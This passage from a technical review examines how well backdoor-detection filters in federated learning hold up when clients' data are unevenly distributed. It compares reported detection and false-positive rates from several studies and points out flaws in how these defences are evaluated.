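|---|---|---|
| *Coward*, α = 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 5% / 95% / 97% | 9% / 97% / 100% |
| Li and Dai, α = 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.9, attacker's rate 0.03 | 0% / 1% / 1% | 89% / 99% / 96% |
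| Li and Dai, same α, attacker's rate 0.05 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Li and Dai's finding that FLAME works better on uneven data therefore holds only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, raising the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.05 increases TPR by 99 or 100 percentage points, whereas changing α changes it by at most one point.

*Coward*'s trend is better supported, because TPR rises with α on all three datasets. A trend on one dataset is weak evidence, since three unrelated values would steadily rise or fall one time in three. Three independent datasets would all trend in the same direction by chance only once in 108 times. However, the datasets may not be independent, because the attacker could have received similarly lopsided data every time if the simulation used the same random seed for each.

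*Coward* attributes FLAME's collapse to the variety among honest updates. In a separate run on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, the malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients and did not stand out in direction. The paper proposes a filter that does not compare clients with each other. The server trains a watermark into the global model by teaching it to give a chosen label in response to a chosen trigger. Honest training mostly preserves this watermark, but planting a backdoor with a different target label tends to erase it. The server therefore rejects any client whose model gives the watermark label on fewer than 5% of the test images.

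This filter did well in all nine combinations of dataset and α, with a TPR of 98% to 100% and an FPR of 1.6% to 9.6%. It has no quota, so uneven data can affect its FPR. As α fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and the data became more uneven, FPR rose from 3.9% to 9.6% on CIFAR-10, from 2.9% to 8.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 1.6% to 8.3% on EMNIST.

In *Coward*, BackdoorIndicator's FPR rose from 23.0% to 31.0% on CIFAR-10 as the data became less even, but fell from 57.8% to 45.6% on EMNIST. In Li and Dai's own EMNIST tests, it rose from 26.9% at α = 0.9 to 40.5% at α = 0.2, with an attacker's learning rate of 0.03. The EMNIST results differ even though both papers took the images for the server's planted backdoor from CIFAR-10.

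### A perfect FPR from a filter that rejects nobody

FoolsGold has the lowest FPR in *Coward*'s comparison, at 0% on CIFAR-100 for all three values of α. Its TPR is also 0%, because it rejected no clients, and the attack succeeded more than 81% of the time. A ranking by FPR alone would put FoolsGold first, ahead of the watermark filter. *Coward* sensibly excludes this result when it marks the best value in bold, but an automatic ranking could easily omit that step.

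*Coward* gives two reasons for the failure. FoolsGold looks for several attackers with similar updates, and here there was only one. It also argues that similarities between updates are very low when the model has 100 classes. Li and Dai found the same pair of zeros in all their CIFAR-100 tests. They counted a client as rejected if FoolsGold gave it a weight below 0.5, so FoolsGold could in principle have reduced the attacker's influence without detecting it. But in their main CIFAR-100 test, attack success was almost the same with FoolsGold (84.4%) as without a defence (84.5%).

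### Sometimes three rejections, sometimes four

FLAME seems to wrongly reject fewer benign clients on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In *Coward*, its FPR at α = 0.9 is 22.6% on CIFAR-100 and 33.4% on CIFAR-10, while its TPR is nearly the same on both. Calculating the average number of rejections from the two rates gives a more mundane explanation.

| FLAME in *Coward* | TPR | FPR | Rejections per round |
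|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.9 | 99.0% | 33.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 62.0% | 37.5% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.9 | 97.0% | 22.6% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.3 | 5.0% | 32.8% | 3.0 |
| EMNIST, α = 0.9 | 100.0% | 22.0% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, stealthier attack | 30.5% | 29.9% | 3.0 |

Forcing three rejections instead of four lowers the minimum possible FPR from 33.3% to 22.2%. FLAME's FPR is close to the minimum in both cases, so the 11-point gap comes from the extra forced rejection, not from how hard the datasets are.

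Multi-Krum also rejects four clients on CIFAR-10 and three on the other two datasets. This number is a setting in Multi-Krum but a result of the clustering in FLAME, so it is odd that the two change together. The settings probably changed between batches of experiments. *Coward* omits "the less critical parameter details", which may include this change and the length of the attack. Every TPR for CIFAR-100 and EMNIST in the main comparison is a whole number, which suggests 100 attack rounds rather than the stated 200. Over 200 rounds, about half the figures should end in .5, as several of those for CIFAR-10 do.

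Rejecting three clients at random would catch the attacker 30% of the time. FLAME's TPR was about the same, at 30.5%, against the stealthier attack, in which the attacker halved its learning rate and used a fainter trigger.

The number of rejections varies even more in the tests with several attackers. With three attackers, Multi-Krum rejects eight of the ten clients in one test and seven in another. Its TPR is 100% in both, but its FPR is 71.4% in the first and 57.4% in the second because it rejects one fewer of the seven honest clients. Readers can still compare FLAME's results across α within one dataset, because the number of rejections stays the same there. Comparing its FPR between datasets, or between *Coward*'s tables, requires correcting for the quota.

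### A filter that does worse on even data

A third set of CIFAR-10 tests, from *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025), includes nearly even data. The tests used four values of α, the largest being 10, which the paper calls IID. Each round had 20 clients, four of them malicious. The attack was 3DFed, which checks whether the server accepted its earlier updates and adjusts its disguise accordingly.

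| α | FLAME: TPR | FPR | FLDetector: TPR | FPR | FLDetector's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 55.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 31.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 21.2% |

FLAME's results change in the same direction here as in *Coward*, and it rejects nine of the 20 clients at every α. But at α = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, its TPR is 2.5% here, compared with 54.4% in Li and Dai's test and 99.0% in *Coward*. Much of this difference is due to the attack. With two other attacks at the same α, Wan and colleagues report a TPR of 100% for FLAME.

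FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates keep departing from the prediction. Wan and colleagues call it counterintuitive that FLDetector performs worse on even (IID) data. They speculate that 3DFed alters its models less when data are even, so the malicious models are closer to FLDetector's predictions and FLDetector flags honest models as malicious.

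The first half of this explanation would account for missed attackers, but FLDetector missed all of them at every α. Only its treatment of honest clients changed. The explanation would cover that change only if FLDetector judged clients relative to one another, so that attackers whose updates matched its predictions made honest clients look suspicious. Measuring both groups' prediction errors at each α would test this, but Wan and colleagues do not report them.

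Their overall score, called CAD (for comprehensive ability of defence), is the average of four percentages:

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\text{main-task accuracy} + (1-\text{attack success rate}) + \text{TPR} + (1-\text{FPR})}{4}$$

A server without any defence scores between 46% and 48% in this experiment, because it gets full marks for FPR and most of the marks for main-task accuracy. FLDetector scores about the same on uneven data (47.1% at α = 0.2) because it rejected no clients. Its score falls to 21.2% on even data (α = 10), almost entirely because its FPR rises from 0% to 100%, which removes 25 points. FLDetector never detected an attacker on either kind of data, so the fall does not reflect a lost ability to detect them. At α = 10 it accepted all four attackers and rejected every honest client.

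Other filters in the experiment responded to α in different ways. DeepSight never caught an attacker, and its FPR was 43.8% at α = 0.2 and 6.3% at the other three values. FoolsGold had a TPR of 30% at α = 0.2 and zero elsewhere, while its FPR went from 60.6% to 68.8%, then to almost zero. Wan and colleagues' own filter had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% at every α. It uses the parameters to estimate how strongly each neuron could react to a trigger, takes the highest values in each layer and separates the clients into two groups by how those values are distributed.

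### Why two settings cannot show a trend

Many papers test one even and one uneven setting, or only an uneven one. *FedBAP* (2025) uses α = 0.9 as its non-IID setting, citing earlier work. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares IID data with α = 0.9. It averages each setting's results over 15 combinations of attacker share and attack round, which makes the averages steadier but still covers only two levels of unevenness.

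Comparing only two values of α can suggest a misleading trend. In Li and Dai's Multi-Krum results, TPR falls from 100% at α = 0.2 to 5.2% at α = 0.5, then rises to 24.4% at α = 0.9. The first two values alone would suggest that more even data make the filter much worse at detecting malicious clients, while the last two would suggest that more even data help.

Comparing only two values of α can miss where the change happens, even when it gets the direction right. In *Coward*, nearly all of FLAME's decline on CIFAR-100 and EMNIST comes between α = 0.6 and α = 0.3, so comparing α = 0.9 with α = 0.6 would have made FLAME look robust to uneven data on those two datasets. On CIFAR-10, most of the decline comes between 0.9 and 0.6. Wan and colleagues found that TPR was close to zero up to α = 0.9 and perfect at α = 10, but they report no values in between, so their results don't show where it rose.

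The labels for uneven data are also inconsistent. *Coward* describes α = 0.9 as mild skewness, while Zhang and colleagues use the same value to represent non-IID data in general. A filter that passes Zhang and colleagues' test could still fail at α = 0.3.

Their results for an existing filter, Spectral, show how little can follow from one pair of settings. Spectral learns to compress and reconstruct model updates, and flags clients whose updates it reconstructs worse than average. Zhang and colleagues report its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR:

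$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

When the data changed from IID to non-IID, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.78 on MNIST, from 0.65 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.90 to 0.55 on questions from Yahoo Answers. It rose from 0.64 to 0.66 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.15 to 0.24 on news articles. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise. Three of the 15 combinations have no attackers. F1 is then zero if there is even one false alarm and undefined otherwise, so the averages depend partly on how the researchers handled those cases.

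### What a sweep over α must hold fixed

A sweep runs the same experiment at several values of α. Five or six values between 0.1 and 10 would cover the range in which these papers found changes, with more where TPR changes sharply. The learning rates, local training, attack and starting round have to stay the same within each sweep. It would be wise to repeat the sweep at several attacker learning rates, since FLAME can go from catching no malicious clients to catching all of them over a small range of rates. If TPR is 0% or 100% throughout a sweep, it can't show how α affects detection at rates between those extremes.

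The experimenter also has to choose whether to hold the attacker's data fixed. Giving the malicious client the same images at every α and redistributing only the rest isolates the effect of the honest clients' data. Drawing many partitions and letting the attacker's data vary is more realistic but needs more runs.

Changing α also changes how much data each client has. With 100 clients, ten equal-sized classes and the class-by-class draws described earlier, the standard deviation of a client's total is 33% of the mean at α = 0.9 and 69% at α = 0.2. A client that makes two passes over twice as many images takes twice as many training steps, so its update will usually be longer. A filter that is sensitive to update length could therefore appear to be sensitive to the mix of classes. Giving every client the same number of images would separate the two effects.

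The filter's own settings must not change with α either. *Poison to Detect* (2025), which concerns a different detection problem, plots F1 against α but uses the best-performing threshold for each α. Its results show what the method could achieve if the right threshold were known, but the operator of a real server has to choose one without knowing α or which clients are malicious. For filters with a quota, the number of rejections must stay constant too.

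Finally, each α needs several partitions and random seeds. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of backdoors in systems that detect network intrusions, used six seeds and paired significance tests, which compare two defences seed by seed. The same design would work for comparing two values of α, but six pairs are not many. With a sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, all six differences must point the same way to reach the usual 5% level. If only five do, the p-value is 22%.

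## Nine defences under six kinds of uneven data

Changing α mainly changes which classes each client holds. Real clients also differ in how much data they have and in what a given class looks like. In a study published in December 2025, Ye and colleagues tested nine filters on several kinds of uneven data and concluded that filters of this type cannot resist backdoor attacks in federated learning. Their results are good evidence against most of the nine filters but support the general conclusion less well.

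### The test conditions

Most of the simulations have 100 clients, 30% of them malicious. The server draws 25 clients per round, so a round includes 7.5 attackers on average. The attackers use a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger into pieces. Each malicious client trains on only one piece, but the finished model responds to the whole trigger. By default, malicious clients poison 20% of their data, and all clients train for three epochs.

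The study uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, EMNIST and three datasets not mentioned earlier in this report. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images. FEMNIST consists of handwritten digits sorted by writer, and LOAN is a table of loan applications.

A defence counts as successful if it keeps the attack success rate below 20% and lowers main-task accuracy by at most three percentage points. The second condition matters because a model that has learned nothing also has no backdoor. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) measured an attack success rate of 0.0% for FLAME in one CIFAR-10 test at α = 10, but main-task accuracy was 10.0%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

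For FLDetector, Ye and colleagues judged success by TPR instead. FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can predict anything, so the backdoor enters the model before then and fades slowly afterwards. Attack success may therefore have been above 20% in some of the cases they count as successes for FLDetector.

### Four kinds of skew, simulated in six ways

Label skew means clients hold different mixes of classes, as when a specialist hospital sees mostly one disease. The study produces it either by giving each client a fixed number of classes, usually two or three, or by drawing the shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1 or 0.5.

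With feature skew, the inputs differ from client to client, as handwriting differs from person to person. One simulation adds random noise to the images, with almost none for the first client and the most for the last. The other uses FEMNIST, which is already divided by writer.

Quantity skew means that some clients have far more data than others, as a large bank has more than a small one. Here a Dirichlet draw with α = 0.5 sets how many examples each client gets, regardless of class.

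Mixed skew combines several of these. In LOAN, each of 51 clients holds the applications from one state, so clients differ in how many applicants they have and what those applicants are like.

Feature skew made little difference in these tests. Results with added noise were almost the same as on even data, and most filters succeeded on FEMNIST. But both simulations are mild, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they are far from enough to represent real feature skew. The study assigns FEMNIST's writers to clients at random and in equal numbers, so a client that receives many writers gets a mix of their styles, and these mixes differ less than the individual styles do. Better tests are rare because, as *FL-CLEANER*, a 2025 paper on another filter, points out, feature skew is hard to simulate unless the dataset comes with a natural division.

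### Which filters failed, and at which step

The study breaks every filter into three steps. The metric is what the filter measures about each client. Amplification enlarges differences in that measurement, for example by comparing clients with one another or with a trusted reference. Identification selects which clients to reject, using a threshold, a fixed number of rejections or a clustering algorithm.

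The table gives the overall pattern for label, noise and quantity skew, which is mainly the pattern on CIFAR-10.

| Filter | What it measures | Where it failed | Attack success there |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | whole updates | α = 0.1 | 91.9% |
| FreqFed | updates converted into frequencies | α = 0.1 | 93.5% |
| FLDetector | departure from a predicted update | α = 0.1 | 96.3% |
| FLShield | loss on each class | α = 0.1 and two classes per client | above 93% |
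| FoolsGold | last layer of the update | label skew | above 92% |
| CrowdGuard | activity in the hidden layers | label and quantity skew | above 90% |
| FL-Defender | last layer of the update | label, noise and quantity skew | above 95% under label skew |
| FLTrust | distance from the server's own update | most settings | above 92% |
| Multi-metrics | several distances between updates | most settings | mostly above 90% |

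In FLAME's measurements, honest clients clustered together on even data, and malicious clients were separate from them. At α = 0.5, the honest clients spread out, but TPR stayed high because FLAME rejects every client outside the main cluster. At α = 0.1, honest and malicious clients overlapped, and FLAME failed.

This can exclude many honest clients. With 25 clients, FLAME's quota is 12 rejections. If FLAME filled this quota and caught all 7.5 attackers, it would also reject 4.5 of the 17.5 honest clients, an FPR of 25.7%. Under the study's definition of success, these false rejections count against a defence only if they lower main-task accuracy by more than three points.

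FLTrust's TPR was usually between 45% and 55%, about what tossing a coin for each client would give. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the server's data and the clients'. That would explain why FLTrust rejected benign clients, but not why it accepted about half of the malicious ones. One possible reason is that 80% of a malicious client's data are clean, so much of its update may point in the same direction as the server's.

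FoolsGold compares clients by the network's last layer, which turns image features into class scores. It worked under noise and quantity skew but failed under label skew, because the last layer also reflects which classes a client holds, and the attackers, like the honest clients, held different classes from one another. Honest clients' last layers also become less alike. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) compared clients' last layers with that of the previous global model and found that honest clients became less similar to it as their data became more varied, possibly less similar than the attackers.

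The ranking reversed on LOAN. FoolsGold and FL-Defender, which both use the last layer, were the only filters that succeeded. The mix of loan outcomes is similar from state to state, so it probably affects every client's last layer in much the same way, which makes the backdoor stand out. The seven other filters failed, including the three that Ye and colleagues rate most highly. Ye and colleagues take these failures as a sign that mixed skew is especially hard to handle. However, LOAN also differs from the image datasets in its type of data, its network and its number of clients. Repeating the test with the same loan applications distributed randomly among clients would show how much of the failure is due to skew.

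FLShield has other clients test each submitted model on their own data. For each class, it compares the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are) with the previous global model's. A backdoored model tends to have a higher loss even when its answers are correct. An honest model trained on only two of ten classes also has a high loss on the other eight. FLShield worked with three classes per client but not with two.

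FL-Defender shows why it helps to separate the steps, since its TPR alone would have suggested that its measurements were useless. Under noise and quantity skew, those measurements clearly distinguished honest from malicious clients, but attack success fell by only 14 to 23 percentage points. The problem was in the amplification. FL-Defender compares every client with a median taken separately along each dimension, and in one plotted case the median along one dimension seems to have come from a malicious client.

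FLDetector's weakness can be written down exactly. If $H_i$ is a matrix describing how client *i*'s update responds to a change in the global model, an honest client's next update is its previous one plus $H_i(G_t - G_{t-1})$. FLDetector uses a single estimate $\hat{H}$ for all clients, so its prediction for an honest client is wrong by

$$(H_i - \hat{H})(G_t - G_{t-1})$$

The $H_i$ are similar on even data, and this error is small. Uneven data make the $H_i$ differ, and honest clients begin to deviate from the predictions, as attackers do.

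Multi-metrics did badly in almost every setting. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023), which introduced the defence, describes it as unaffected by how uneven the data are, but tested that claim against a different attack. Ye and colleagues suspect that Multi-metrics loses information when it adds up a client's distances to all the others. It also selects a fixed number of clients, and they see no obvious way to choose that number.

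### How many attackers a filter must catch

On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that a TPR above 95% was generally enough for a successful defence, while a lower TPR let in enough malicious updates to plant the backdoor. At a TPR of 95%, the server still accepts about three malicious updates every eight rounds.

The 95% figure depends on how many attackers there are. If a share π of the clients is malicious, their share of the accepted updates is

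$$\frac{\pi(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})}$$

If 30% of clients are malicious and the FPR is zero, a TPR of 95% reduces the malicious share of the remaining clients to 2.1%, while a TPR of 50% reduces it to 17.6%. A TPR of 81% is enough to reach 2.1% if 10% of clients are malicious, and 49% is enough if 4% are.

An experiment with fewer attackers fits this calculation. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, ran DBA on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 with four malicious clients among 100. Without a defence, nine of ten models ended with an attack success rate of at least 80%. FLTrust caught 42% of the malicious updates, yet attack success averaged 6.6%. FLAME caught 83%, and attack success was 8.8%.

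The match may be partly luck, because FLTrust also limits the influence of the updates it accepts. It rescales every update to a standard length and gives less weight to those that differ more from the server's. A malicious update can therefore be accepted and still have little influence, which TPR does not measure.

In a run that starts badly, a low TPR may be partly a result of the defence's failure as well as a cause of it. Once a poisoned update enters the global model, every client in the next round starts from a model that contains some of the backdoor. Ye and colleagues note that this makes later attacks harder to detect. Their TPRs are averages over all rounds, so the 95% line may only separate runs that went well from runs that went wrong early. Deliberately letting through a fixed share of malicious updates, and varying that share, would show how many the model can tolerate.

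### Harder tasks and quieter attackers

The filters did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and on CINIC-10 they failed in almost every case. FLShield also failed on CINIC-10 when the data was even. On CIFAR-10, the filters failed in more cases with 34-layer and 50-layer versions of the network than with the 18-layer version.

Ye and colleagues explain this by saying that honest clients' models develop in more varied directions on a harder task, which hides the attackers. The amount of training may also contribute, since clients with 4.5 times as many images take 4.5 times as many steps. Using the same number of steps on both datasets would separate the two explanations.

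Filters also did better against less careful attackers. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded when they poisoned 40% or 50%. In the same setting, FLAME failed when attackers trained for one epoch but succeeded when they trained for three, six or nine. FLAME's good result with two classes per client therefore depends on attackers training for the default three epochs, when they could choose to train for only one.

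A much stealthier attack can succeed even when data is evenly distributed. Syros and colleagues had malicious clients mark images from only one class, and the marked images made up 1.25% of those clients' data. The results below are from their CIFAR-10 setup, which was otherwise close to Ye's, with the same type of network, learning rate and batch size, and 25 clients per round, though only 20% of all clients were malicious.

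| Defence | Attack success, α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 | Even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.3% | 95.3% | 85.5% |
| FLAME | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 88.7% |
| FLTrust | 99.2% | 97.4% | 76.6% | 90.4% |
| FoolsGold | 79.7% | 73.1% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.8% | 98.2% | 73.9% | 86.0% |

FLAME's two near-zero figures don't count as successes, because main-task accuracy fell to 59.4% at α = 1 and to 10.0% at α = 10. Syros and colleagues tested nine defences, including two of their own, and none met both of Ye's conditions on CIFAR-10 at any of the four levels. FLTrust, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum failed just as clearly on even data, so uneven data can't explain their failure here.

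### Where the leading filters start to fail

Ye and colleagues also increased label skew in small steps for the three best filters. On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working when α fell below 0.4, or when each client had only one class. In their main comparison, FreqFed stopped working somewhere between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. FLShield stopped working in the same α range, and also when the number of classes per client fell from three to two. On CINIC-10, FLShield never worked.

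FLAME's two limits are hard to reconcile. A simple measure of label skew is the chance that two images picked at random from the same client belong to the same class. With ten equally common classes and many clients, a Dirichlet draw makes this chance roughly (1 + α)/(1 + 10α). The table compares it with how much the amount of data varies between clients, assuming 100 clients.

| Setting | Chance of the same class | Standard deviation of data per client ÷ mean | FLAME on CIFAR-10 |
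|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes per client | 33% | small | works |
| Two classes per client | 50% | small | works |
| Label skew, α = 0.5 | 25% | 44% | works |
| Label skew, α = 0.4 | 28% | 49% | at its limit |
| Label skew, α = 0.1 | 55% | 95% | fails |
| Quantity skew, α = 0.5 | 10% | 139% | works |

FLAME failed at α = 0.4 but not under quantity skew or with two classes per client, even though the two-class split concentrates classes more. So neither the concentration of classes nor the amounts of data alone can explain the failure. A Dirichlet draw over classes varies both at once, and FLAME may be unable to handle the combination. The draw also makes clients uneven to different degrees, so that one has a single class and another has six.

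The study says every filter "necessarily" has a limit, but where that limit falls depends on more than the filter. Attackers who train for one epoch move FLAME's limit from one class per client to at least two. FLAME already failed on CIFAR-10 at higher values of α in *Coward* and in the tests by Wan and colleagues.

There may not be a single crossing point either. On EMNIST, Syros and colleagues measured attack success rates against FLAME of 13.5% at α = 1, 56.8% at α = 10 and 3.0% at α = 100. Multi-Krum was closer to the expected pattern, with attack success falling from 80.8% to 16.8% and then 2.5% at the same α values. An operator who knew only that FLAME's limit is α = 0.4 would wrongly expect it to be safe at α = 10.

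### One class per client

The study's most general argument is about an extreme case in which each honest client holds images of only one class. The attack is also different, because malicious clients train on unusual images, unlike those of the honest clients, and give them the attacker's label.

Suppose a client submits an update trained on pictures of an unfamiliar object, all labelled "frog". The client may be an attacker with mislabelled pictures, or an honest client whose frogs belong to a rare species. If the received model, images and labels are identical in both cases, the updates are identical too, and a filter that uses only updates must reject both clients equally often. For such a pair, TPR equals FPR however good the metric is.

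This argument is sound only if nobody else can tell what the pictures show. It fails if the server has trustworthy labelled examples of the same objects, or if honest clients hold similar images and can test the model on them. It also applies only to a single client. Several attackers working together may leave a pattern across their updates that is not visible in any single update.

FoolsGold was the only filter that stopped the attack in the CIFAR-10 experiment. It succeeded because all the malicious clients drew their unusual images from the same distribution and so sent very similar updates, while honest clients with different classes sent very different ones. FoolsGold had failed under milder label skew because the data differed from one attacker to the next.

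FoolsGold's success may have come with false positives. If the honest clients are spread evenly over ten classes, about four in five of those in a round will share their class with another honest client in that round, and FoolsGold might mistake them for attackers. For this case, Ye and colleagues report attack success and TPR, neither of which measures false positives.

With FLDetector and FLShield, malicious clients looked better than honest ones on both metrics, with more predictable updates and lower losses. According to Ye and colleagues, the global model had trouble learning from honest clients because their updates conflicted, so it learned from the attackers, whose updates agreed. The metrics did differ between the two groups in this experiment, but in the opposite direction to the one the filters are designed to detect. A server could not simply reverse the rule, because it would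 not know when to do so.

An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can also evade it. Ye and colleagues mention adding random noise to the malicious updates or training them to be less alike. Without a common pattern to detect, the server would again have to judge each client on its own.

### How far the pessimism is justified

Ye and colleagues expect better metrics, amplification or identification to improve filtering only marginally. Their main results come from one attack, DBA, with a single trigger and target label. They argue that this is enough because a filter that cannot resist DBA will do even worse against more advanced attacks.

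The evidence partly supports them. Lian and colleagues compared DBA, which splits the trigger among four clients, with an attack in which all four used the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10, FLAME's TPR was 83% against DBA and 78% against the complete trigger, while FLTrust's was 42% and 36%. Splitting the trigger did not make the malicious updates harder to filter, so unusual evasiveness on DBA's part does not explain why Ye's filters failed.

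But FoolsGold is a counterexample to the general claim. It failed against DBA with two classes per client and succeeded against the other attack with one class per client. The order of attacks from easiest to hardest to detect varies between filters because each filter detects a different trace.

The share of attackers is another reason for caution. Thirty per cent might be plausible if three of ten companies collude, but in a network of ten million phones, the size Sun and colleagues suggest for real systems, it would mean three million compromised devices. With fewer attackers, a filter could work with a lower TPR, but the tests with four malicious clients show that an attacker with a small share can still succeed against an undefended server.

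The nine defences also leave out probing filters such as BackdoorIndicator and *Coward*'s, which plant something in the global model before clients train it. *Coward*'s filter still worked at α = 0.3, below FLAME's limit in Ye's tests, but it was tested with only one attacker per round and not at α = 0.1. The argument about identical updates would apply to probing filters too if the attacker's data could pass for an honest client's, but that argument doesn't show that they fail on less extreme data.

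Uneven data may also hinder the attacker. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) notes that backdoors are harder to plant when clients' data differ, because of how the server averages their updates. The paper's own filter, MESAS, reduced attack success to 2.4% in a test where clients held randomly chosen classes in random proportions, while other defences left it between 53% and 90%. MESAS is not among the nine defences Ye tested, so this result has not been checked under the same conditions.

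Another option is to make honest clients more alike before filtering. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the clients' training that keeps the features their models extract close to those of the global model. Against DBA on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with 30% of clients malicious, attack success was 3.4%, compared with 74.1% without a defence. But the data were only mildly uneven, at α = 1, and ordinary Multi-Krum lowered it to 2.2% in the same test. A test at α = 0.1 is needed to show whether the extra training helps where filters like FLAME fail.

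*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, advises servers to filter more conservatively when data are uneven and suggests that strong skew may require a trusted signal such as a validation dataset. Conservative filtering protects honest clients with unusual data, but it will usually lower TPR. With 30% attackers, a filter that needs to catch 95% of them can tolerate little loss of TPR.

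Despite their general conclusion, Ye and colleagues recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield when data are only mildly uneven. They also suggest letting each client keep part of the model to itself, or fine-tune the shared model on its own data, so that a backdoor in the shared part has less effect. An operator would have to know how uneven the clients' data are to follow the first recommendation, and the server cannot check this directly.

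## What an average over attack types conceals

Ye and colleagues ran most of their tests with a single attack. Testing several attacks is better, but averaging, the obvious way to summarise the results, can give a figure that is far from each attack's result.

The comparison by Abacha and colleagues shows what the average conceals because it reports the result for each attack alongside it. Four of the 20 clients are malicious, and α is 0.5. Each malicious client trains on the whole trigger in the centralised attack and on one piece of it in the distributed attack (DBA). The third attack, Neurotoxin, puts the backdoor into parameters that honest clients rarely change, so honest training overwrites it more slowly.

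Three of the defences have not been described yet. FedGrad compares how clients update the network's last layer. AlignIns checks whether updates agree in direction and in the signs of their entries. SPMC looks for groups of clients with consistent updates and weights clients by group. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Centralised | Distributed | Neurotoxin | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
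| None | 99.8% | 46.4% | 99.5% | 81.9% | 99.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| FLAME | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Snowball | 5.0% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| FoolsGold | 70.4% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 25.9% | 70.4% |
| FedGrad | 0.9% | 0.9% | 99.9% | 33.9% | 99.9% |
| AlignIns | 87.8% | 1.0% | 93.2% | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| FLShield | 99.7% | 28.6% | 99.6% | 76.0% | 99.7% |
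| SPMC | 99.5% | 38.9% | 99.8% | 79.4% | 99.8% |

Two of the three attacks on FedGrad almost never succeeded, while the third, Neurotoxin, almost always did. The mean attack success rate of 33.9% conceals this difference. FedGrad's TPR was 100% against the first two attacks and 1% against Neurotoxin, which averages to 67%, the same as if the filter had missed one attacker in three under every attack. Against Neurotoxin it also rejected 98% of the honest updates, so more than nine in ten of the updates it accepted were malicious.

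FedGrad has a lower mean attack success rate than AlignIns (33.9% against 60.7%) but a higher rate under the worst attack (99.9% against 93.2%). Of the eight defences, FedGrad ranks fifth by the mean and last by the worst attack. This reversal is less important than it seems, because a backdoor that works 93% of the time is about as useful to an attacker as one that always works.

The averages also hide that AlignIns has trouble with uneven data, while FedGrad has trouble with Neurotoxin. When Abacha and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on even data, AlignIns kept the success rate of all three attacks below 0.3%. FedGrad still let Neurotoxin succeed 99.9% of the time, and its mean hardly changed. On MNIST with uneven data, the two defences' means are almost equal, at 33.5% and 35.0%, although FedGrad fails against Neurotoxin and AlignIns against the centralised attack.

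### How the choice of attacks moves the mean

If a filter has a mean of μ over *n* attacks, and the testers add *m* attacks that each give the result *e*, the new mean is

$$\mu' = \frac{n\mu + me}{n+m}$$

Suppose the CIFAR-10 test also included seven slight variations of the centralised attack, and FedGrad handled each of them as well as the original. The mean attack success against FedGrad would fall from 33.9% to 10.8% and its mean TPR would rise from 67% to 90.1%, even though the filter had not changed and Neurotoxin still got through.

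Including a second version of one attack can also change which defence looks better, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold has a lower mean than FedGrad, at 25.9% against 33.9%. Counting the centralised attack twice raises FoolsGold's mean to 37.0% and lowers FedGrad's to 25.6%, which puts FedGrad ahead. Counting Neurotoxin twice instead keeps FoolsGold ahead, at 19.8% against 50.4%.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called Nash averaging to address this problem in machine-learning benchmarks generally. Applied to backdoors, the method uses a game in which one player picks a defence and the other picks an attack, and either may mix several options at random. Each attack's weight in the average is its share of the attacker's mix at equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing their own mix. Copies of an attack share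 the weight of the original, so adding them does not change the average.

For FoolsGold and FedGrad on CIFAR-10, the equilibrium weights are 59% on the centralised attack, 41% on Neurotoxin and zero on the distributed attack. At these weights, both defences score 41.9%. With all eight defences in the game, the centralised attack gets no weight and the distributed attack gets 61%. FedSurrogate and FLAME then tie at 1.8%, and the weights depend on differences of less than one percentage point between these two defences.

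Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which competitors are compared and that users lose control over the weights. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that users cannot give important tasks more weight and that the method may judge competitors on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Both problems appear in this example. An operator who expects mostly centralised attacks would learn little from an average that leaves them out.

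### Attacks that are weak without a defence

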